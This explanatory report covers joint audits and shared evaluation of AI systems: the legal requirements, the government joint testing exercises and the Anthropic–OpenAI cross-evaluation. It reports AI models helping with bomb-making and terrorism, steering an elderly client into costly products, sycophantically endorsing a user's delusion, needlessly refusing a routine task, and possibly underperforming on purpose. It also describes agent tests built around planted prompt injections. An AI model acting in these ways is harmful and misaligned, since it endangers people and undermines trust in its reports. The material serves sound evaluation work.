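# Joint Audits and Shared Evaluation Infrastructure for AI Systems

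## What a joint audit is

In a joint audit, two or more parties agree on an AI system to examine, the test material and the rules, then carry out the examination and compare or merge their findings. The parties can be AI developers, outside testing groups or government institutes. The practice is only a few years old. Government institutes ran their first joint tests of language models in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in September 2026 both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

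Unlike accountants and aircraft inspectors, people who work on AI have no settled idea of what an audit is. For a review of AI audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two thirds of the 58 proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also repeat a complaint from earlier literature that much of what is called AI auditing has no independent oversight. They searched databases in November 2024, so their review does not cover the company exchanges of the past two years.

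### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, testers might tell a language model to break into fifty practice computers, each with a known security hole, and count how often it succeeds. An *audit* checks a system, or a developer's claims about it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion others can rely on. If the developer has announced that its model cannot break into such computers, an outsider could audit that claim by going through the test logs and publishing a verdict.

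A company can do well in every evaluation and still fail an audit, for instance because it skipped a safety review that its own policy requires. Writers use these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit in this sense does both, with deep access to information that the company does not publish. The proposal uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

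The *protocol* is the written rules of an evaluation: the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the scoring, and which runs to exclude. A protocol for the break-in test might allow ten attempts per computer and count a success if any of them works. Such details can affect the result more than the choice of model does. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A tester who allows one attempt would therefore report about 30%, while a tester who allows ten would report about 97% for the same model on the same computers.

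A *harness* is the software that runs a model on tasks, gives it tools and records what it does. Here, it passes the model's commands to the practice computer and stores the replies. *Elicitation* is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance before they measure it, such as spending a week trying different prompts and tools before the scored run. If they do too little, they may conclude that a model is weak when the real problem was a badly written prompt.

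An evaluator with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs, like anyone with an ordinary customer account. With *white-box access*, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). A researcher needs white-box access to look inside the model, during the break-in test, for signs that it has recognised the test. Neither kind includes access to the developer's internal records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records as well, and to interview staff.

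### Five things the parties can share

The parties to an audit can share the target (the same version of the same model), the data (the test items), the protocol, the execution (running the tests) and the report. For an audit to count as joint, they must share at least the target and the protocol, and they must compare or combine their findings. Without a common target, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the testers. Differences in protocol can also make results, such as the 30% and the 97%, look like a disagreement about the model.

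Four arrangements come up again and again, and they share very different amounts:

| Arrangement | Target | Data | Protocol | Execution | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers test each other's models | Each opens its model to the other | Usually each its own | Usually each its own | Separate | Usually two |
| Several governments test one model | Shared | Shared, sometimes with translations | Shared | Divided among the institutes | Usually one |
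| An evaluator works inside a company | Shared, and may include unreleased models | Partly shared | Open to negotiation | Often on the company's machines | Usually the evaluator's |
| Two auditors sign one report | Shared | Shared | Shared | Divided, with mutual review | One |

Under this definition, two developers who each run their own tests on the other's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, have exchanged audits more than they have conducted a joint one. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works at the company with excellent access to its internal systems, is also a borderline case. The work becomes joint only when the evaluator and the company follow the same protocol and compare their findings. Government testing comes closer to meeting the full list. The two auditors who issue one report share everything on it, but they come from a different industry.

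### Two auditors for one set of accounts

The term "joint audit" comes from financial auditing. French law requires a company that publishes consolidated accounts, which present a parent company and its subsidiaries as a single business, to appoint at least two statutory auditors from separate firms. The auditors divide the work, review each other's work, and sign a single report. If they cannot agree, the report must set out both opinions.

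A joint audit rule is meant to make auditors harder to pressure. A finance director who wants approval for favorable accounting has to persuade two firms, and if the company replaces one of them, the other still knows where the problems are. But each firm may free-ride, relying on the other to catch errors. Joint audits also cost more because two teams have to learn the same business.

The evidence that joint audits work is weaker than the argument for them. Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier, Kettunen and Lesage reviewed the literature in *Joint Audit* (2013) and found only limited evidence that joint audits improve quality and somewhat firmer evidence that they cost more. The most favourable evidence comes from Sweden, where a second auditor is voluntary. In *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (2012), Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues found that companies that had chosen two auditors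 had better accounts and paid higher fees. But companies that volunteer for a second auditor may well have been more careful to begin with, and statistical controls only partly remove that difference. Researchers also can't observe the errors that both auditors missed, so they often infer quality from how far a company's accounting estimates depart from a statistical model's predictions.

For AI, this is relevant to the case of two independent examiners with one client, where it is a reason not to assume that a second examiner adds much. It has little bearing on the other three rows of the table, where the partner is a competitor, another government or the company under examination.

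### Why share, and what sharing puts at risk

Brundage and colleagues argue that without shared assessment, nobody can compare safety practices across AI companies, so a weakness common to the whole industry stays hidden until something fails. An auditor who has worked with several developers can recognise a pattern that each of them would think was unique to itself, and can recommend one developer's good safeguards to the others.

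Sharing an audit also saves work. Few hospitals or ministries have the staff to investigate an AI system on their own before buying it, but one credible audit can serve all of them. Developers benefit too, since they can answer each question once instead of several times in different formats.

Access is probably the strongest reason for a joint audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. They expect such assessments to reveal less and less, because companies may use their riskiest systems only internally and may withhold details that would help criminals. Models may also learn to perform below their ability on purpose. An outsider can't overcome any of these obstacles without the developer's help. The paper's best evidence that such help is useful is the testing of unreleased models by the UK AI Security Institute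 and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence for giving outsiders early access, but it doesn't show that two parties with a common protocol find more than one capable outsider would.

The main worry about joint audits is that a close relationship between evaluator and developer weakens scrutiny. Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access, so one who hopes to evaluate the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. Brundage and colleagues report that developers currently grant non-public access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. They borrow most of their remedies from accounting. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard terms would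 stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would observe a cooling-off period. They also propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

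Several authors work for organisations that test AI systems or would sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in calling for more auditing. But their affiliations make their account of who holds the power in these contracts more persuasive, because evaluators gain little by publicising their own dependence.

### Who now requires or promises outside audits

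Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

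Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to review them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

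The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act that requires it to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, but the developer sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company with a weak framework. The audit provisions also don't require the auditor to run any evaluations of the model.

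TechNet, an industry coalition, attacked the bill from the opposite side, though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet's representative Ninia Linero told a committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. That doesn't resolve Linero's concern about what auditors would measure against. The Act refers them to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still thin for frontier AI. Two competent auditors at two developers could therefore use quite different methods, and their reports would not be comparable.

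California regulates AI auditors but leaves audits mostly voluntary, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". It does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in the state, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a California State Senate press release, the office of the bill's author also calls the framework voluntary. Developers have a legal incentive to be audited, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

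The law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Where practicable, the agency must accept audits that a company has already undergone for a similar purpose.

California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months.

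Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for designation. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, without reconciling them. The order also set 16 November 2026 as the date for recommendations on whether to place designated auditors inside frontier companies. A separate California law, SB 1119, does compel companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

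At the federal level there is only a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to have four layers: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that checks them again, and a board committee that receives both sets of findings. A company could therefore use an evaluator, who can measure a model without judging the company. The Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

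In *Schellman CEO*, a November opinion piece on the Accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a stake in the answer, but the question is fair and applies to the state laws too. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but its audit provisions don't name a body to certify it. California can remove an auditor from its register for a confirmed violation. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies. The new body could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation.

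## Testing on common data and a common protocol

When two teams test the same model on the same tasks and get different scores, the cause may be chance, a bug, or a choice that neither team thought to write down. A common protocol can prevent differences of the third kind if it specifies those choices in enough detail. Government institutes have spent the past two years learning how much detail is needed, mostly by getting different scores and then looking for the reason.

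### What the teams have to hold fixed

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it normally picks each one partly at random from a set of likely candidates. Testers control how random this choice is, how much the model may write, and a good deal else. To measure the same thing, two teams need to agree on at least the following:

| Choice | What the teams have to settle |
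|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, who hosts it, and whether the host runs a compressed copy |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and any cut-off that rules out unlikely tokens altogether |
| Prompts | The wording of the instructions, any worked examples, and whether to tell the model to reason before it answers |
| Tools | Which programs the model can use, and how those programs respond |
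| Limits | How many tokens the model may spend on a task, and how many attempts it gets |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a pass, and how to combine several attempts into one score |
| Judge model | Which model grades the answers, and with what instructions |
| Failed runs | Whether a run that crashes or hits a limit counts as a failure, gets a second try, or drops out of the results |

### Why the same tasks matter

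Common tasks also make small differences easier to detect. In an invented example, two teams run one model on the same 200 tasks. The first team records 114 passes (57%) and the second records 100 (50%).

If the teams exchange only their totals, they have to treat the results as two separate samples. The standard error of the gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce, is √(0.57 × 0.43/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200), or about 5 percentage points. The 7-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the teams would probably attribute it to chance.

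Now suppose they compare results task by task:

| | Second team: pass | Second team: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First team: pass | 94 | 20 |
| First team: fail | 6 | 80 |

The two teams' results agree on 174 tasks, which cancel out because tasks are easy or hard for both teams alike. The results disagree on the other 26, splitting 20 to 6. The standard error of the gap is now √(20 + 6 − 14²/200)/200, or about 2.5 points, so the same 7-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If the two protocols were equivalent, the 26 disagreements should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as lopsided as 20 to 6 would occur about once in a hundred times.

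Since the model and the tasks are the same, the likely cause is the protocol, or the way one team carried it out. Separate data would have hidden this. The comparison doesn't show which team is right, but it gives the teams 26 transcripts to read first.

### Three teams test one model in 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brings together government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Just before its first meeting, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this as a pilot meant to compare methods. The teams used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and acknowledged that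 at least two were probably too easy to show differences between the best models.

The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But the Singaporean team got 89.9%, against 96.4% for the American team and 94.8% for the British one. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

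More than six points of apparent weakness at arithmetic thus had nothing to do with the model. But the teams looked for a problem because their scores disagreed. If all three had made the same mistake in extracting answers, they would have agreed on a wrong score, and probably nobody would have checked.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, the teams varied their prompts on purpose. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

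| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The scores differ by more than nine points for one model on one benchmark. The American and British teams differed in both the reasoning and the instructions, so it's hard to say which change mattered most. A fourth run with detailed instructions and no reasoning would have helped to separate the two effects. The Network reported the whole range of scores, which is more honest than picking one but less convenient for anyone who needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

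Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the prompt's examples of step-by-step reasoning were in English for every language, which may explain some of the gap.

### The same test in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise on this language problem, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The participants tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, they tested models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.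 The requests covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules).

In an exercise like this, the protocol has to cover translation, because a harmful request that sounds natural in English but stilted in Telugu is no longer the same test item. Graders also have to apply the same standard to answers in languages their colleagues can't read. The full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), therefore includes guidelines for translators and annotators as well as scoring criteria.

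The participants used one judge model alongside human annotators. Based on that experience, they added a second judge model in the next exercise so that they could distinguish weaknesses common to judge models from those specific to one model. They also moved the judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet to avoid influencing the annotators, who were supposed to check those verdicts.

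### Testing agents in 2025

In July 2025 the Network finished its third exercise, on agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as an email account or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the exercise's two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity.

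In the fraud and leakage strand, the participants gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was a larger model with private weights, and Model B was a smaller one with public weights. The tasks came in three types, each with its own definition of a pass:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does the job and ignores or rejects the planted instruction.
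- A user asks for something harmless but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it avoids the harm or asks for clarification.

Model A passed 46% of the time on average across the languages, and Model B passed 23%. Their combined pass rate in English was about 40%. Model A did best in English, at about 57%, and Model B did best in French, at about 35%. The pass rate reached 60% to 70% for some combinations of model and risk, compared with a best of about 99% in the earlier conversational exercise.

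Seah and colleagues cautiously suggest that models become much less safe once they have tools. They may be right, but their comparison meets almost none of the conditions in the table of things to hold fixed. The models, tasks, topics and amounts of data all differed, as did the definition of a pass. In the agent exercise, an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work its tools on a risky but harmless task. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English for technical reasons, so technical failures probably account for part of the drop from 99%.

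Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, found that both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the models couldn't follow the planted instructions as well in Farsi. It also noticed that many harmful tasks stopped halfway because a tool call failed. If the team is right, the models would become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

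The exercise was too small to support strong conclusions about individual languages. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, and the participants ran each combination of model and language only once. Translating the tools added more noise. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool it referred to, so the tool failed for a reason unrelated to the agent.

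### When the judge model disagrees with people

Human annotators and two further models, C and D, graded the agents' work. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Model C disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks on average, and Model D on about 28%. In the worst language, the figures were 36% and 41%. Model D was an odd choice for grading Telugu, since its developer claims support only for English, but it was useful for testing how well a model grades in a language its developer doesn't claim to support.

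With a disagreement rate of 23%, replacing the human annotators with the judge could move a pass rate by as much as 23 points if all the errors went the same way. They mostly did, because both judges tended to be more lenient than the annotators. In one case, an agent was told to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the task as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task, then stopped to ask the user a question. The annotators failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. But in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter than the annotators, so a single correction for leniency wouldn't work across languages.

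The human grades weren't a perfect standard either. Annotators disagreed about whether it is safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and about whether unblocking a website is always harmful. They could also consult the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet. If some did, the true disagreement between people and judges may be higher than the published figures.

The French team found a simpler problem in the judges' instructions. Before grading the agent, the judge had to work out which of three types of task it was looking at, including whether the user was malicious. The testers already knew the type of every task, so the French team wrote an alternative prompt that left out this step and removed a possible source of error.

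### What changed when the testers varied the settings

The cybersecurity strand comes closest to a controlled experiment on protocols. The testers gave two open-weight models, E and F, hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The Cybench benchmark has 40 professional-level puzzles, and the Intercode benchmark has 79 easier ones. The testers started from a baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per puzzle and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

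The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else. In the baseline for the prompt experiments, Model E solved 67.5% of tasks on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Changing the prompts lowered some average scores by about five points, but prompts had no significant effect in a statistical model that estimated the effects of all the settings together. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, both agents usually found a way to run it from the command line. Their scores fell slightly, but on Intercode Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F used 120 times as many. A protocol that fixes the tools but not the token budget could therefore miss the main effect of removing a tool.

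Two teams could use the same temperature and still not test their models under equivalent conditions, because temperature can affect models differently. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse at high temperatures while Model F barely changed. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, as does UK AISI's summary. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right, because a separate count of Model E's commands shows the same decline. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different commands and its average score fell by about 39%.

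This is probably because the testers had set other sampling rules differently for the two models. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens, and only from the smallest group that together held 95% of the probability. Model E had no such cut-off, so at a high temperature it could choose much less likely tokens, making its output more random than Model F's at the same temperature.

The number of attempts mattered too. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E had similarly mixed results on 39. As with the break-in test, the score therefore depends heavily on whether one success in ten attempts counts as solving the puzzle. Extra attempts also reduced the uncertainty in the average, but this levelled off after about five.

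Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes for Model E on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. The larger budget didn't help because the model mostly repeated itself. Model F tended to give up early rather than run out of tokens. Both models struggled with the harder puzzles, and Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might benefit from the extra tokens.

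The testers also found that some puzzles were broken. Both agents failed one Intercode puzzle on all ten attempts, at least partly because the test computer couldn't download a file that was available on the open web. Another puzzle directed the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A stronger agent might have avoided some of these failures. Still, if one team drops the broken puzzles and the other counts them as failures, their scores won't match.

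### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

The 2025 exercises mostly varied settings within one pipeline, the chain of software that runs and scores a test. In June 2026, Singapore's and Korea's institutes reported the results of a test they had agreed on together but had each built their own software for. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, used twelve everyday office and customer-service scenarios, six from each institute, with no attacker involved. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with a partner company and sends out the notes of the last meeting. The notes mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing the partner, and the agent has to keep that remark inside the company.

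The institutes used the same scenarios, three agents, judge model and grading criteria, and each ran every agent ten times on every scenario. But they built their own tool environments, and Singapore cut runs off after 60 steps while Korea did so after 150 messages. Another model played the user. It talked directly to the agent in Singapore's version, but in Korea's the agent had to call it as a tool.

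On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's. Almost all of the gap came from correctness. The agent met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60, but it missed part of the task more often in Korea's environment. Each set of 60 runs consists of ten repeats of six scenarios, so a single scenario that is harder in one environment can move the total by up to 17 points.

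On Korea's six scenarios, part of the difference comes from the treatment of unfinished runs. Singapore dropped 17 runs that hit its limit, whereas Korea had none to drop. If Singapore had counted them as failures, its scores would have moved closer to Korea's for Models A and B, though slightly further away for Model C:

| Agent | Singapore, unfinished runs dropped | Singapore, unfinished runs counted as failures | Korea |
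|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| Model B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Model C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

For Model A, the two institutes would have reported the same figure. Neither way of treating runs that hit the step limit is obviously correct, since an agent that runs out of steps has failed its user, but the limit may have been too low. The institutes just need to choose one before they see the results.

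The two pipelines also produced different top agents on Korea's tasks. Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs (93.5%, against 86.4% for Model A), while Model A came first in Korea's (90.2%, against 84.5%). A customer relying on only one institute's results could therefore choose a different agent depending on which institute ran the test.

Other findings held in both institutes' software, and these deserve the most trust. When a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop, Models A and C usually did the job correctly in both environments, but they rarely or never kept all the supplier information confidential. Model B met every applicable safety criterion for that scenario in both environments. If the institutes had shared one pipeline, a quirk in it could have produced this result. Independent software makes that explanation much less likely, so building everything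 twice has some value even though it makes the scores harder to match.

Grading improved a great deal over 2025. Human reviewers checked a 10% sample and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes credit narrow, factual questions, such as whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". Agreement on entire runs is harder to achieve. It was reported at 91.7%, up from between 72% and 77% the previous year, though the models and tasks had also changed.

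One remaining disagreement shows how a careless agent can earn credit for safety. An agent had to summarise a list of software problems and remove any secrets, but it read only the titles, so it never saw the secrets. The judge praised it for handling the data safely, but the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable. Baek and colleagues leave such cases out of the safety score and report how often they occur. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, the share was 2.5% in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's, so the two safety scores are based on rather different evidence.

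The simulated user was another source of variation. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it switched roles and began to act as the assistant. In one flight-booking run, the agent reported that it couldn't find the reservation, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number. Both institutes had used the same model as the user, so a protocol evidently has to specify what information that model is given about the scenario, as well as which model to use.

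### The Network's advice, step by step

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* sets out the steps of an evaluation, from choosing a goal to fixing bugs. It builds on a draft by the American standards agency NIST and concentrates on ready-made capability tests that software can score.

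The evaluator first writes down why the test is necessary and what it should measure. The goal should be specific; for example, "Can the model answer graduate-level science questions?" is about right, while "Is it good at science?" is too vague. Next the evaluator surveys existing benchmarks and checks whether each one measures the chosen ability, whether it is too easy or too hard, and whether the model may have seen the answers in training. The evaluator should also decide at this stage whether automatic scoring makes sense, because people can be tempted to measure whatever is convenient for a machine to grade. The Network wants a sample of the machine's grades checked against human ones.

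On the protocol, the Network says evaluators should always keep scoring the same but may need to vary how they get answers out of the model. Both models need the same prompt if the aim is to compare their responses to it. But if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, a prompt that suits one and confuses the other gives an unfair result. Two teams in a joint audit can therefore follow a common protocol with different prompts, as long as they agree on how much effort each will put into finding a good one.

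To stop that effort from inflating the score, the Network recommends splitting the tasks into three groups with no overlap. The evaluator explores with two to five tasks, adjusts prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This is sound in principle but leaves few tasks for the final score when a benchmark is small. Of the 200 tasks in the invented example, about 50 would remain. If the two teams disagreed at the same rate on those 50, their 7-point gap would equal 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.8, even with paired results. Cybench would keep only 8 to 12 of its 40 puzzles. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark doesn't need as large a share for tuning. Teams that share a benchmark would also have to use the same split, or one team would tune on tasks that the other had saved for its final score.

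During tuning, the evaluator records the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the company hosting it and whether its safeguards are on. Hosting matters because two providers can serve the same model with different limits or levels of compression. Results still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests, so the Network advises running each task several times.

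The remaining steps are mostly good software practice. Evaluators label each version of the test, keep complete logs of the model and the judge, and start with small trial runs. They read transcripts, especially of failures, to find bugs. They also watch for models that cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, or that mention being tested. They report the uncertainty of their results.

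The guidance has two gaps that matter for joint audits. It omits most of what is particular to agents and refers readers elsewhere for advice on designing tools and isolated test environments, although the Network's own agent exercises had shown how much trouble these cause. It also has no procedure for when two teams' results differ. The 2024 pilot had already suggested *preregistration*, in which the parties agree on the method and the reporting of results before collecting any data. The new guidance calls it best practice, but only in the glossary, and does not include it in the sequence of steps.

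Governments wrote this guidance, not the companies under test, but developers can still influence the results. To catch a faulty copy of a model, the Network tells evaluators to compare early scores with the developer's published ones and investigate any large difference. That would have caught a problem like Singapore's 89.9%. But an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the scores differ will tend to miss errors that make them agree. Reading a random sample of transcripts before looking at the developer's figures would reduce this bias and take little more work than the checks the Network already recommends.

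## Rival developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own in-house safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August they published the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) gives Anthropic's account, and OpenAI (2025) gives its own under almost the same title. Both companies called the exercise joint, but unlike the government institutes, they didn't try to agree on a protocol, and each mostly used tests it already had.

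Both companies ran their tests through the API, which software developers use to send text to a model. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that are separate from its models, because the filters would have blocked many of the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which may add their own instructions and filters.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
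|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Subjects | Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, ability to undermine oversight | Obeying the right instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination (making up facts), scheming |
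| Claude's step-by-step reasoning | Off in the main test | On in most tests |
| Rival's reasoning text | Not available for the tests | Available |

All six models are out of date. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, and both companies have since released several generations of models. The scores are now useful mainly as evidence of how well this kind of testing works.

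### What Anthropic found

For its most labour-intensive test, Anthropic had one model question another. A version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse harmful requests played the user and invented the setting, working from 250 starting prompts. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4 as the judge and hid the tested model's name from it. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of prompts.

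They concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly at odds with what its makers intended. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When the developer's instructions encouraged compliance, both models gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, and a simple, direct request was usually enough. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 played a financial adviser whose firm wanted higher fees, and it moved a cautious 68-year-old widow into risky products that would roughly triple what she paid. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

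Caution occasionally led o3 to refuse needlessly. The judge gave it a high score for this in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one of the high-scoring conversations, o3 was playing a security assistant and refused even to look at a routine document.

The report's summary is more favourable to OpenAI's reasoning models than the detailed results are. It rates both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but the body groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures. The summary also exempts o3 from the general problem with sycophancy, but in one conversation o3 went along with everything a simulated cancer patient said when she claimed that her oncologist was poisoning her, then added organised crime and several murders to the story. The lead o3 had on misuse depended partly on which automated auditor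 was used, since a second one, which investigated each model 50 times without set scenarios, found o3 no harder to misuse than the Claude models.

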